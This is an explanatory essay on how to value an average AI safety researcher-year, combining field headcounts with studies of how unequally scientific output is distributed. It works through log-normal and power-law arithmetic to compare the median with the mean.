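# Heavy-Tailed Researcher Productivity and the Value of an Average AI Safety Researcher-Year

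## What a safety researcher-year is and how it enters risk estimates

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns the worst cases, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Technical researchers look inside models to learn how they reach their answers, or test them for dangerous abilities. Others work on policy, standards and international agreements. The field is young and very small compared with the AI industry. People who fund it or are thinking of joining it want to know how much one more person achieves, and some have tried to estimate it.

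Most such estimates start from the researcher-year, which is one person doing research full time for one year, or roughly 2,000 hours. Two people working half time for a year make up one researcher-year, as does one person working half time for two years. The unit measures only time, so a year from a new doctoral student counts the same as a year from the inventor of a method that half the field uses.

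Estimators convert research time into reduced risk using the per-researcher risk-reduction factor, which is the fall in the probability of an AI catastrophe that they attribute to one researcher-year. Despite its name, the factor applies to each year of work, so it is counted five times for a researcher who stays for five years. It is an absolute reduction, subtracted from the probability itself. If the chance of catastrophe would have been 10 per cent and one year of someone's work brings it to 9.9999 per cent, the factor for that year is one in a million.

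### Dividing the total effect by the total effort

The simplest way to get the factor is to guess what the whole field achieves and divide by the time it spends. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that 1,000 researchers working for ten years lower the probability of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. Together they put in 10,000 researcher-years, so:

risk-reduction factor = 0.01 ÷ (1,000 × 10) = 0.000001

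Each researcher-year gets the credit for one in a million. (Writers on internet forums about AI risk sometimes call this quantity a "microdoom".)

A figure like that is easy to reuse in different decisions. Someone choosing a career can multiply it by the years they expect to work, so ten years in the field would lower the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000. They can then multiply by the number of people at stake. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, one researcher-year saves 8,000 lives in expectation. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), written by a student facing this sort of choice, found almost no earlier attempts to work it out. The student thought this was probably because any attempt "ends up wishy-washy". The student's own calculation, which used a longer chain of assumptions than the single division above, valued a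 career in safety research about as highly as giving about $5 million a year to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell.

Funders can do the same calculation in dollars. If a researcher-year costs $200,000, another invented figure, then saving 8,000 expected lives costs $25 each, while GiveWell estimates that its best charities save a life for several thousand dollars. Even if the factor were a hundred times too high, the grant would still look good. This partly explains why people who already favour safety work are not much troubled by how rough the factor is.

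This becomes a problem when a funder compares two safety programmes, because the same factor applies to both and cancels out, however wrong it may be, leaving only a count of the researcher-years that each programme adds. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, makes a calculation of this kind for BlueDot Impact, a seven-person organisation that runs introductory courses. More than 7,000 people have taken part in the courses, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. The guide assumes that the courses made each of those people about 10 per cent more likely to join the field, and so credits BlueDot with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. It concedes that a fuller estimate would have to allow for alumni who later leave the field and for the courses' outside facilitators. If each of the 100 careers lasts five years and consists of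 research, they add up to 500 researcher-years. At one in a million per researcher-year, BlueDot would have lowered the probability of catastrophe by a twentieth of a percentage point.

Every step of that sum treats all careers as equally valuable. This assumption is implicit in the unit, so the arithmetic works whether or not anyone believes it.

The total effect used in the division is also a weak point. Nobody has measured how much safety research has lowered the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened, and there is no world without the field for comparison. The one percentage point in the example is a guess, and its plausibility depends on the assumed starting risk. It would halve a risk of 2 per cent but remove only a twentieth of a risk of 20 per cent. Even a correct total would give only the average effect of the researcher-years already worked, whereas a newcomer wants to know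 the marginal effect, the difference that one more researcher makes to the field as it stands. The marginal effect is probably smaller, since early recruits tend to take the most promising problems first.

### Who counts as a researcher

The other half of the division, the effort, looks easier to measure. 80,000 Hours reports that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. The later figure comes from a September 2025 count of about 600 full-time staff in technical AI safety and about 500 in other safety work. A similar count in 2022 found about 300 and 100, respectively. The number of technical staff had been growing by about 21 per cent a year, and at that rate it would reach about 760 by the end of 2026.

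The count's compiler listed about 70 technical organisations and 45 others, then made informed guesses at the staff of each from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. The technical list includes 50 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, along with many university groups and very small non-profits. Several entries include people who would not usually be called researchers. The technical total includes the staff of a training fellowship and of a shared office for safety organisations. The other total includes 50 people at the European AI Office, which enforces EU law on AI, and 20 at the campaign group Pause AI. These people may well lower the risk, some perhaps by more than most researchers do, but their work does not count towards researcher-years as defined above.

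The omissions are probably larger. A university scientist who studies how to make language models refuse dangerous requests, but belongs to no organisation with "safety" in its description, is left out. Among 954 papers from the 2026 meetings of ICLR and ICML, two big machine-learning conferences, that a language model had classed as AI safety, only about one in six had a traceable tie to a known safety organisation or funder. The tracing missed some ties, and a paper on a safety topic may have little to do with catastrophe. Even so, considerably more people seem to publish on safety than work at safety organisations.

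Other estimates differ mainly because they count different groups of people. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* refers to "only a few thousand people" working on the most important challenges from AI. The Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) makes a narrower estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, concluding that the people focused on safety at the AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred.

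The value of a researcher-year depends on who is counted as a safety researcher. If the invented one percentage point of risk reduction over ten years is divided among 600 people, each researcher-year accounts for 1.7 in a million. The figure falls to 0.9 in a million with 1,100 people and 0.3 in a million with 3,000. The estimate can therefore vary fivefold even if everyone counted is equally productive. The example's 1,000 researchers is a round number, not an estimate, though it is close to the 2025 count.

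### Mean, median and heavy tail

"Typical" can refer to the mean or the median, which are easy to confuse. The mean, or average, is the total divided by the number of people, and the median is the value that half the people fall below. In many groups the two are so close that it doesn't matter which one a speaker intends. For example, the mean and median heights of adult women are about the same.

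Now take two invented groups of ten researchers and count the useful results that each person produces in a year.

| Group | Results per person | Total | Mean | Median | Top person's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 | 50 | 5 | 5 | 14% |
| Uneven | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 9, 20 | 50 | 5 | 3 | 40% |

The two groups produce the same total and therefore have the same mean. The mean describes most members of the even group fairly well, but in the uneven group seven of the ten people fall below it, and the person who matches it ranks third. A distribution is skewed in this way when most people are bunched at low values and a few have much higher ones. It is heavy-tailed when those few large values make up a large share of the total. There is no sharp line between skewed and heavy-tailed distributions, but the mathematics of skewed distributions gives ways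 to measure the degree.

A heavy tail also makes the mean sensitive to individual researchers. When the best researcher leaves, the mean of the remaining nine drops only from 5 to 4.8 in the even group, but it drops to 3.3 in the uneven group, where the median stays at 3. An estimate of the average in such a field therefore depends heavily on whether the sample includes the one or two exceptional people.

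Suppose the thousand researchers in the invented example are as unequal as the uneven group, and that each person's share of the risk reduction is proportional to their share of the results. The second assumption is a strong one, since a field might depend on a handful of breakthroughs to which ordinary results add very little. Under both assumptions, the average researcher-year is still worth one in a million, because the total risk reduction and the number of researchers are unchanged. A year of work is worth 0.2 in a million from the least productive researchers, 0.6 in a million from the median researcher, and 4 in a million from the most productive person in each ten.

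Even if output is very unequal, there is a reasonable case for applying the one-in-a-million figure to someone about whom nothing is known. A student who cannot tell how productive they will be compared with other researchers is, for the purpose of the estimate, a random draw from the field, and the expected value of a random draw is the mean. Most draws fall below the mean, but the rare very large ones make up the difference. This holds only if newcomers resemble the people already in the field, and the case weakens as soon as there is any evidence about the person. After a year or two of research, the student will have some evidence, and so will a mentor or an admissions panel.

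It weakens further for programmes, which choose their participants and can look at where they go afterwards. In the same guide, 80,000 Hours says that talent is often heavy-tailed, with top performers considerably more productive than their peers, and gives this as a reason to recruit highly skilled people. The same point applies to the estimate of nearly 100 careers. If the people whom BlueDot's courses tipped into the field have the same spread of productivity as the uneven group, including its tail, then 100 careers are worth 100 average ones. If they all come from the lower half, because the strongest candidates would have entered the field without a course, then 100 careers are worth 36 average ones.

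## How unequally scientific output is distributed

The two groups of ten in the last example are fictional, but people have counted the output of real scientists for a century. Alfred Lotka, an American statistician, published the first general rule for how that output is distributed in 1926. *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (Bensman and Smolinsky, 2016) retraces how he arrived at it. For chemistry, Lotka used the 1907–1916 index of *Chemical Abstracts*, a journal of summaries of chemistry papers. He counted the entries beside each name beginning with A or B, which gave him 6,891 authors and 22,934 works. For physics, he used Felix Auerbach's table of the history of physics up to 1900, which gave him 1,325 physicists and 3,398 works. Auerbach had included only outstanding contributions, so Lotka hoped that this list would reflect quality as well as volume.

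Lotka found that the number of authors with n works is roughly proportional to 1/n², so for every 600 authors with one work, about 150 have two, 67 have three and 38 have four. If the pattern continues without limit, 61 per cent of authors have only one work. Among Lotka's chemists the actual share was 58 per cent, although the average chemist had 3.3 works.

A rule of this form, in which the number of people with output n is proportional to n raised to a fixed negative power, is called a power law. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law appears as a straight line whose steepness gives the size of the exponent. Lotka plotted his data this way and fitted lines with slopes of 1.888 for the chemists and 2.021 for the physicists. Both are close to 2, which is why the rule is called the "inverse-square law".

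To get those slopes he left out the most productive people. He ignored the part of the graph beyond 30 works for the chemists and 17 for the physicists, because so few people had written that much that the counts became erratic. Bensman and Smolinsky calculate that he thereby dropped 17 per cent of the chemists' works and 13 per cent of the physicists'. The dropped part included Emil Abderhalden, a Swiss biochemist with 346 entries, who alone accounted for 1.5 per cent of the works of 6,891 people. (Lotka gave all the credit for a joint paper to its senior author, so Abderhalden had help.)

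The omission hides how badly the law fits that range. If the number of people with n works is proportional to 1/n², their combined output is proportional to n × 1/n², or 1/n. Adding this up from 1 to 346 gives authors with more than 30 works about 38 per cent of all output, whereas the real chemists in that group produced 17 per cent. Lotka's law is quite accurate for the many people who write a little, but it overstates the output of the few who write a lot.

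### Price's square-root law

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, proposed a simpler rule in his 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science*. He suggested that half of the papers in a field come from the square root of the number of people publishing in it. Ten people would write half of the papers in a field of 100, and 100 people, or 1 per cent, would do so in a field of 10,000. Of the roughly 1,100 people who worked on AI safety in 2025, 33 would write half of the papers.

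The evidence is against Price's rule that the square root of the number of authors write half of the papers. Glänzel and Schubert (1985), in *Price distribution*, derived the probability distribution that satisfies the rule and found no empirical support for using it to model publication counts. Kwiek and Roszka (2024), in *Top Research Performance Over Three Decades*, studied 152,043 Polish scientists and their 587,558 articles from 1992 to 2021. From 2016 to 2021, 33,167 people published in medicine. By Price's rule, 182 of them should have written half of the articles, but the top 1 per cent, over 330 people, wrote only 12 per cent.

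Price's rule works better in tiny fields. Only 50 people in Poland published on energy between 1992 and 1997, and the top five wrote a third of the articles, so the top seven (the square root of 50) may have written fairly close to half. But the rule wrongly implies that output becomes more concentrated as a field grows. The number of publishing scientists in Poland quadrupled over the 30 years, but the top tenth's share of output hardly changed.

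### Later measurements

Other researchers have measured top shares directly, meaning the fraction of all output that comes from the most productive 1, 10 or 20 per cent of people. As a benchmark, if Lotka's law held up to a maximum of 346 works per author, the top tenth of authors would produce a little over 60 per cent of all works.

Kyvik (1989), in *Productivity differences fields of learning, and Lotka's law*, found less inequality than that among tenured staff at Norwegian universities. The most productive 20 per cent wrote half of the output, and the most productive half wrote almost 85 per cent. Inequality was about the same in the natural sciences, medicine, the social sciences and the humanities. More recently, research professor Dag Aksnes said in Science Norway's *Women in academia publish more than people think* that around 10 per cent of researchers earn more than 40 per cent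 of Norway's publication points, a weighted count of publications.

Kwiek and Roszka divided their 30 years of data into five six-year periods. In each period they ranked everyone with at least one article in a Scopus-indexed journal, separately in 15 disciplines of science, engineering and medicine. The ranking gave an article in one of the most prestigious journals almost ten times the weight of an article in one of the least prestigious. The top 10 per cent produced between 43.8 and 46.6 per cent of the output in every period, and the top 1 per cent produced between 10.1 and 11.6 per cent. These shares varied more between disciplines than between periods. In 2016–2021 the top tenth wrote 39 per cent of the articles in mathematics, 45 per cent in computer science and 58 per cent in pharmacology. Poland's concentration of output is not unusual. Kwiek and Roszka cite an earlier survey of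 17,211 academics in 11 European countries in which the top tenth produced about half of the research.

Citations are more concentrated than papers, and their concentration has grown. *Global citation inequality is on the rise* (Nielsen and Andersen, 2021) analysed 26 million papers by 4 million authors. The most-cited 1 per cent of scientists had 14 per cent of all citations in 2000 and 21 per cent in 2015. Over the same period the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything, rose from 0.65 to 0.70. Growing teams could explain some of this, since a paper with 50 authors adds its citations to 50 people's totals. But when Nielsen and Andersen divided citations among co-authors and left out physics and astronomy, where some author lists are very long, the share of the top 1 per cent still rose from 14.7 to 19.6 per cent.

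In *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026) collected Google Scholar citation counts in September 2026 for scientists at eight universities, including Cambridge, Princeton and ETH Zurich. The top 10 per cent of scientists at each university held between 53 and 69 per cent of the citations, and the top 1 per cent held between 14 and 30 per cent. To keep out students and postdocs, they excluded anyone with fewer than 500 citations and subtracted 500 from everyone else's total. At Princeton this removed 3,519 of 5,973 people and lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.885 to 0.802.

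Research output in computer science, where much technical AI safety research appears, has become more unequally distributed in the last few years. In *Behind the Paper Explosion*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) split the credit for each preprint equally among its authors. They found that average output per author hardly changed between 2021 and 2025, while the Gini coefficient rose by about 11 per cent. People who published in both years increased their output on average, some much more than others who had started at a similar level. The overall average hardly changed because many new authors entered, many of them with a small share in a single paper.

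### Why the measured shares disagree

Daniel and Todd's review, *How much does performance differ between people?*, reports far less inequality among scientists than any of these studies. It reports that the top 1 per cent of scientists with long careers write 4.0 per cent of the papers and receive 7.2 per cent of the citations. Both numbers are estimates from a statistical model that Roberta Sinatra and colleagues fitted in 2016 to the records of 2,887 physicists. The sample included only physicists with at least ten papers, a publishing career of at least 20 years and a paper at least every five years.

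The Polish study included anyone with one article in six years, including doctoral students. In its last period, 58 per cent of the people had been publishing for less than ten years. Including people with short careers can make output look more concentrated, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 career scientists write 50 papers each on average and are as unequal as the physicists, so that their top 1 per cent, ten people, write 4 per cent of the 50,000 papers. If the group also includes 4,000 people who write five papers each and then leave research, it has 5,000 people and 70,000 papers. Its top 1 per cent are now 50 people, all career scientists, who write about 7,100 papers, or 10 per cent of the total. Its top 10 per cent write about half. These shares are close to the Polish ones, even though the career scientists' output has not changed.

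So the 4 per cent and 10 per cent figures are both right, for different populations. The length of the period also matters, since a six-year window can include one person's busiest years and another's parental leave, while such differences even out over a whole career. The same physicists are more unequal in citations than in papers because total citations depend on both how many papers a person writes and how often each is cited, and both vary between people.

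Daniel and Todd also compare the physicists with people in ordinary jobs of medium complexity, such as cooks. They give the top 1 per cent of workers in such jobs 3.7 per cent of the output, and use this to argue that the gap between heavy-tailed and other distributions can be modest in practice. 80,000 Hours repeats a range of 3 to 4 per cent for regular jobs in its summary of the review, *How much do people differ in productivity?*

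The 3.7 per cent appears to be a mistake. Another table in the review puts a worker at the 99th percentile at 1.7 times the median, and one at the 99.99th percentile at 2.2 times. If almost nobody produces more than 2.2 times the median, the top 1 per cent can't be producing 3.7 times the average. Daniel and Todd assumed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 31.8 per cent of the mean, and on that curve the top 1 per cent produce 1.85 per cent of the output, half the stated figure. The top 1 per cent of cooks would then produce nearly twice the average, while the top 1 per cent of long-career physicists produce four times the average, even though those physicists are a carefully selected group.

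| Population | What is counted | Top 10% | Top 1% | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish scientists with an article in the period, 1992–2021 | Articles | 44–47% | 10–12% | Kwiek and Roszka |
| Physicists with long careers (fitted model) | Papers | 24% | 4.0% | Daniel and Todd |
| Physicists with long careers (fitted model) | Citations | 34% | 7.2% | Daniel and Todd |
| Authors worldwide, 2015 | Citations | – | 21% | Nielsen and Andersen |
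| Scientists with at least 500 citations at eight universities, 2026 | Citations above 500 | 53–69% | 14–30% | Frahm and Shepelyansky |
| Jobs such as cook (fitted model) | Output | 16% (31% as printed) | 1.9% (3.7% as printed) | Corrected from Daniel and Todd |

### Power law or log-normal

Researchers still dispute Lotka's choice of a power law. Its main rival is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the paper count follows a bell curve. Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration*, found that a log-normal distribution describes the paper counts of 26,876 Brazilian scientists who had held a prestigious research fellowship. These scientists also had long careers, with at least ten articles and ten years of publishing, and averaged about 90 articles each.

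A power law and a log-normal distribution can look almost the same on a log-log graph like Lotka's. The power law gives a straight line, and the log-normal gives a curve that bends downwards. If the log-normal has spread σ, its slope steepens by 2.3/σ² each time output rises tenfold. With σ = 2, the slope might go from 2.0 to 2.6, which is easy to miss when only a handful of people are at the far end of the graph. For the long-career physicists, whose paper counts have a σ of about 0.57, the slope steepens by 7, so the curve is easy to tell from a straight line.

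In 2009, Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman made the standard case against identifying power laws by eye. They re-examined 24 data sets that other researchers had described as power laws. According to Daniel and Todd, Clauset and his colleagues ruled out a power law in seven cases, and in 16 of the other 17 another distribution fitted about as well. They also criticised fitting a line to a double-logarithmic graph and trusting a close fit. Lotka's lines fit his shortened data almost perfectly, but Bensman and Smolinsky point out that his law rests on this unreliable method.

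The choice of curve matters mainly for extrapolating beyond the data, because anyone can work out the top share within the data by adding up papers. In an example from Daniel and Todd, the data analyst Michael Tauberg used two standard software packages to fit a power law to the number of weeks that authors spend on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list. The packages gave similar exponents, 2.08 and 2.20, but the first implies that the top 1 per cent of those authors hold 71 per cent of the weeks and the second implies 46 per cent. In a field of 1,000 researchers the top 0.1 per cent is one person, so claims about what a one-in-100,000 researcher would achieve there depend almost entirely on the choice of curve.

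In a related debate among work psychologists, Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis claimed in 2012 that individual performance in general follows a power law, not the bell curve that personnel researchers had long assumed. James Beck and colleagues replied in 2014 that many large departures from the bell curve result from how researchers measure performance. Their examples of measures without such departures included the time call-centre staff take over a call and the points professional basketball players score per minute.

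Daniel and Todd have doubts about the statistics on both sides. Beck's team compared the bell curve only with the exponential distribution, which is not heavy-tailed, because their software could not fit power laws to several of the data sets. In a 2016 follow-up, Aguinis and colleagues fitted a power law to everything and tried no alternative, though some of their own graphs look log-normal. The two camps also mean different things by performance, which can refer to how people behave at work or to the results they get. For scientific papers and citations, 80,000 Hours more usefully asks what share of the total comes from the top 10 or 1 per cent, rather than which curve fits. It adds that log-normal distributions usually seem to fit better.

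### Dividing the credit for joint papers

Most papers have several authors, so every count needs a rule for sharing the credit. Full counting gives each author credit for a whole paper, while fractional counting gives each of n authors 1/n of a paper. Someone who writes 30 papers, each with nine co-authors, has an output of 30 under full counting and 3 under fractional counting. Under Lotka's method, which credits only the senior author, the same person could have anything from 0 to 30.

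Full counting also makes a field look more productive as its teams grow. Li and colleagues show that the average fractional output equals the average full count divided by the average team size. If the typical computer scientist appears on twice as many papers as before, but the papers have twice as many authors, output per person has not changed.

The share of output produced by the top researchers seems to depend little on the choice of method. Kwiek and Roszka repeated their analysis with fractional counting, and without weighting journals by prestige, and report very similar patterns. Kyvik's inequality figures also stayed essentially the same when he adjusted for co-authorship and type of publication. The ranking of individuals is probably less stable, because fractional counting greatly reduces the output credited to people who join many large teams but not to those who work alone.

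Fractional counting doesn't measure what each person did either. In *Methods for measuring the citations and productivity of scientists across time*, Petersen, Wang and Stanley (2009) split papers and citations from six leading journals equally among coauthors, and acknowledge that this gives some people too much credit and others too little. They also list the errors caused by identifying people by surname and initials. Two scientists called J. Wang can be counted as one very prolific author, which exaggerates the top share. A scientist who changes surname or sometimes drops a middle initial can be counted as two less prolific authors. The Brazilian study mostly avoids these errors by taking each person's papers from a CV that the person maintains.

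### What papers and citations leave out

A paper count gives every paper the same value, but papers differ even more than people do. Frahm and Shepelyansky studied the articles of 15 Nobel laureates, including Einstein and Feynman. On average, a laureate's most-cited 10 per cent of articles received 71 per cent of the citations, and the bottom half received 2.7 per cent.

Citations partly correct for this, but they depend on much besides the quality of the work. Kwiek and Roszka describe a study by Vincent Larivière and Yves Gingras of 4,532 papers that each appeared in identical form in two journals. The copy in the more prominent journal received twice as many citations. *Top performers and top journals* (Kwiek and Roszka, 2026), a newer study of much the same Polish scientists, found that the most productive tenth differ from everyone else almost entirely in how much they publish in the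 top journals. The most prolific scientists therefore also get the most help from journal prestige, which may be one reason why citations are more concentrated than papers.

Location and topic have similar effects. *Leading countries in global science increasingly receive more citations than other countries* (Gomez, Herman and Parigi, 2022) compared the text of nearly 20 million abstracts and found that papers from leading countries get more citations than similar papers from elsewhere. *Massive covidization of research citations and the citation elite* (Ioannidis, Bendavid and colleagues, 2022) found that 98 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2020 and 2021 were related to COVID-19. A scientist who worked on coronaviruses could join the top 1 per cent by citations without becoming any better at research.

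A lot of useful work produces no paper. Someone who shows that an approach fails and tells colleagues may save them a year, but neither count records it. The same is true of mentoring, software that others rely on, and results that a company keeps private. Much of AI safety work is of this kind, since the 2025 headcount includes people who draft regulations or run organisations. Counts of authors also leave out researchers who published nothing in the period, so papers are distributed more unequally than the tables show.

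Paper and citation counts do not subtract for harmful work, which is their most serious omission for an estimate of risk. A safety test that wrongly reassures people, or a technique that mainly makes dangerous systems more capable, adds to its author's paper count like any other work, and to their citations if others build on it. Daniel and Todd note that there is little data on the harm individuals do, because most measures of performance cannot go below zero. They mention financial returns and cost-benefit analyses of about 370 American social policies as measures that can, and both include large negative values.

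Negative values also distort the top share. In the uneven group of ten, suppose one of the two people with a single useful result had instead done harm equal to nine results. The total falls from 50 to 40, the mean falls from 5 to 4 and the median stays at 3. The top person still has 20 results, but their share of the total rises from 40 to 50 per cent. If the harm had equalled 29 results, the total would be 20 and the top person's share would be 100 per cent, even though eight other people had done useful work.

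## Average, median and top share in a skewed field

Most studies of scientific output report top shares. A funder who wants to value a year of an ordinary safety researcher's work also needs to know how far that person's output falls below the average. If output follows a log-normal distribution, its spread σ determines both the top shares and the ratio of the median to the average, so either can be calculated from the other.

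### The arithmetic of a log-normal field

The spread σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of output. Moving up the distribution by one standard deviation therefore multiplies output by e^σ, where e is about 2.718, instead of adding a fixed amount. If σ is 1.28, someone one standard deviation above the middle produces 3.6 times the median, and someone equally far below produces 0.28 of it. The average of those two people is 1.94 times the median, because the one above gains more than the one below loses. For the whole distribution, the relation is:

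mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

With σ = 1.28, the exponent is 0.82 and the mean is 2.27 times the median, so the median researcher produces 44% of the mean.

The next step is to find how many people fall below the mean. Statisticians write Φ(x) for the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its centre, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is 0.84. On the logarithmic scale the mean is σ²/2 above the median, which is σ/2 standard deviations. It follows that:

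share of people below the mean = Φ(σ/2)

With σ = 1.28 this is Φ(0.64), or 74 per cent.

The top share needs a cut-off, z, which is the number of standard deviations above the centre at which the top group begins. It is 0.84 for the top fifth, 1.28 for the top tenth and 2.33 for the top 1 per cent. To get from people to output, count each person in proportion to what they produce. This keeps the shape of the bell curve and moves it to the right by σ standard deviations. The cut-off is then only z − σ above the new centre, so:

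share of output from the top group = Φ(σ − z)

*Measuring social inequality with quantitative methodology* (2014) derives an equivalent formula for the bottom of the distribution, from the share of people and the share of the total below a threshold. Such formulas are common in research on incomes. Kobayashi, Yamauchi and colleagues (2019) note in *Bayesian approach to Lorenz curve using time series grouped data* that the result depends only on σ. Two fields with the same σ have the same top shares even if everyone in one produces ten times as much.

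### Two worked cases

If the top tenth produce half of the output, slightly more than in the Polish data, σ must equal 1.28, the cut-off for the top tenth, because Φ equals one half only at zero. The median researcher then produces 0.44 of the mean, as calculated above, and the less productive half of the field produces a tenth of the output. The 26 per cent of researchers who are above average produce 74 per cent of it.

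Suppose instead that the top fifth of researchers produce half the output, as Kyvik found among tenured Norwegian academics. Then σ is 0.84, the median researcher produces 0.70 of the mean, and 66 per cent of researchers produce less than the mean.

If the invented field of 1,000 researchers follows the first case, and each person's share of the risk reduction again matches their share of the output, a researcher-year is still worth one in a million on average. The median researcher's year is worth 0.44 in a million, while the average is 5 in a million for the top tenth and about 0.56 in a million for everyone else. In the second case, the median researcher's year is worth 0.70 in a million, and the average is 2.5 in a million for the top fifth and about 0.63 in a million for the rest.

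The table covers some of the measured populations. For each one, σ comes from the published top shares or a related measure of inequality, and the formulas give the other columns.

| Population or case | σ | Top 10% | Top 1% | Median as share of mean | People below mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-career physicists, papers | 0.57 | 24% | 4% | 0.85 | 61% |
| Top fifth produce half | 0.84 | 33% | 7% | 0.70 | 66% |
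| Long-career physicists, citations | 0.87 | 34% | 7% | 0.69 | 67% |
| Polish scientists, articles | 1.16 | 45% | 12% | 0.51 | 72% |
| Top tenth produce half | 1.28 | 50% | 15% | 0.44 | 74% |
| Authors worldwide, citations in 2015 | 1.5 | 59% | 20% | 0.32 | 77% |

The log-normal curve fits these populations fairly well. For the Polish scientists, with σ estimated from the top tenth's share, the formula gives an output share of 12 per cent for the top 1 per cent, close to the measured 10 to 12 per cent. For authors worldwide, the top 1 per cent's share of citations implies a σ of 1.52, and the Gini coefficient implies 1.47.

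The log-normal fits less well elsewhere. With σ = 0.84, the more productive half should write 80 per cent of the output, but Kyvik measured almost 85 per cent. The gap may arise because some of his academics published nothing, and a log-normal distribution cannot include zeros. Kobayashi and colleagues found that most of the more flexible curves they tried fitted Japanese household incomes better than the log-normal.

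A power law and a log-normal give nearly the same value for the median researcher but very different values for the best. Newman (2005), in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, shows that when a power law's exponent α is above 2, the top fraction P hold a share of the total equal to P^((α − 2)/(α − 1)). If the top tenth hold half, α is about 2.43 and the median is 0.49 of the mean, compared with 0.44 under the log-normal. The top 1 per cent then hold 25 per cent of the total instead of 15, and the top 0.1 per cent hold 12.5 per cent instead of 3.5. In the invented field, the top 0.1 per cent is one person, whose researcher-year would be worth about 125 in a million under the power law and 35 in a million under the log-normal.

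### Whether "heavy-tailed" says enough

Daniel and Todd call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail is heavier than that of an exponential distribution. By that definition every log-normal distribution is heavy-tailed, however small its σ. AGB, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to this in a reply to their review. AGB simulated 10,000 values from several log-normal distributions and added up the share of the top 1 per cent. With σ = 0.1 it was 1.28 per cent, hardly more than the 1 per cent that complete equality would give. It was 2.22 per cent with σ = 0.32 and 9.5 per cent with σ = 1. (The formula gives 1.3, 2.2 and 9.2 per cent. Even with 10,000 values, a simulation misses the last figure slightly.)

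AGB was worried about an argument that had become common on the forum, which held that performance must be log-normal because it depends on several factors multiplied together, that it must therefore be heavy-tailed, and that the top 1 per cent must therefore matter a great deal. Todd had made a similar claim in the same discussion, writing that the product of two bell-curve factors, such as intelligence and effort, can have heavy-tailed outcomes. AGB multiplied two factors that each had a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, like IQ scores, and found that the top 1 per cent produced 1.6 per cent of the total.

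Daniel agreed with the mathematics. He said he had revised the summary partly to stress top shares and to discourage treating "heavy-tailed" as a yes-or-no property. He still found the term useful, because people who call something log-normal usually mean that it looks clearly more unequal than a bell curve. AGB would have preferred to drop the term, since its technical and everyday meanings differ.

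AGB is right that the label "heavy-tailed" alone does not give a number to use in an estimate. On the bell curve for cooks and similar workers, the top 1 per cent produce 1.85 per cent of the output. On a log-normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation, σ is 0.31 and they produce 2.2 per cent. The log-normal curve is heavy-tailed by the technical definition and the bell curve is not, yet the median is at least 95 per cent of the mean on both. The case for adjusting the value of a safety researcher-year therefore rests on the measured spreads for scientists, which are two to five times as large as the spread for these workers.

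### The average under Lotka's rule

The mean behaves worse under Lotka's inverse-square rule. With no upper limit on output, 61 per cent of authors write a single paper, so the median author has one. To find the mean, multiply each number of papers, n, by the share of authors who write that many, which gives n × 0.61/n², or 0.61/n. Then add the results:

mean = 0.61 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …)

The sum that gives the mean grows slowly but without limit, so a Lotka field with no cap on papers per researcher has no finite mean, although its median is one paper.

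The mean is finite only if there is a maximum number of papers per author, and it rises with that maximum, while the median stays at one paper. The mean is about 2.5 if the maximum is 30, the cut-off Lotka used for his chemists, and about 3.9 if it is 346, the output of his most prolific chemist. It would be 4.6 with a maximum of 1,000 and 6.0 with 10,000, since each tenfold increase adds about 1.4 papers.

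The chemists in Lotka's data averaged 3.33 papers, which is between the values for the two cut-offs. Without those who wrote more than 30 papers, the average was about 2.8.

Any list of real authors has a finite average, even if the distribution behind it has an infinite mean. Newman explains that if the sample is drawn repeatedly, most samples have a modest average, but occasionally one contains an enormous value that pulls its average far above the others. The average of one sample is therefore a poor guide to the next. Among 6,891 authors who followed the unlimited rule exactly, one could expect somebody to have written more than 4,000 papers.

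The real maximum of 346 suggests that chemists' output has a practical ceiling. Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, reanalyzed Lotka's full chemistry data, including the prolific authors Lotka had left out. The best-fitting pure power law had an exponent of 1.97, which still implies an infinite mean, as does any exponent of 2 or less. Smolinsky then added a factor that halves the expected number of authors for about every 40 additional papers. This curve has a finite mean and fitted significantly better, though he warned that with nearly 7,000 authors even small differences between curves look significant. Both curves were furthest from the data for authors with one paper, not in the tail.

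Other general forms of the rule also include a limit. The version in *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) has separate parameters for the greatest possible output of a scientist, the exponent, and the share of people with the minimum output. Top shares also depend on the range of a power law, with inequality becoming more extreme as the law covers more orders of magnitude. *Formalization of the generalized Pareto principle and structural typicality of the 20/80-rule* (2026) examines six data sets that a power law plausibly fits over their whole range. In the most unequal of these, 2.4 per cent of cases account for 97.6 per cent of the total, and in the least unequal, 15 per cent account for 85 per cent, compared with 20 and 80 per cent in the familiar rule.

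When a power law's exponent is only slightly above 2, the mean is finite but very sensitive to the exponent. Tauberg's software gave two exponents for the bestseller list, 2.08 and 2.20. By Newman's formulas, the median author is at 0.14 of the mean with the first and 0.30 with the second.

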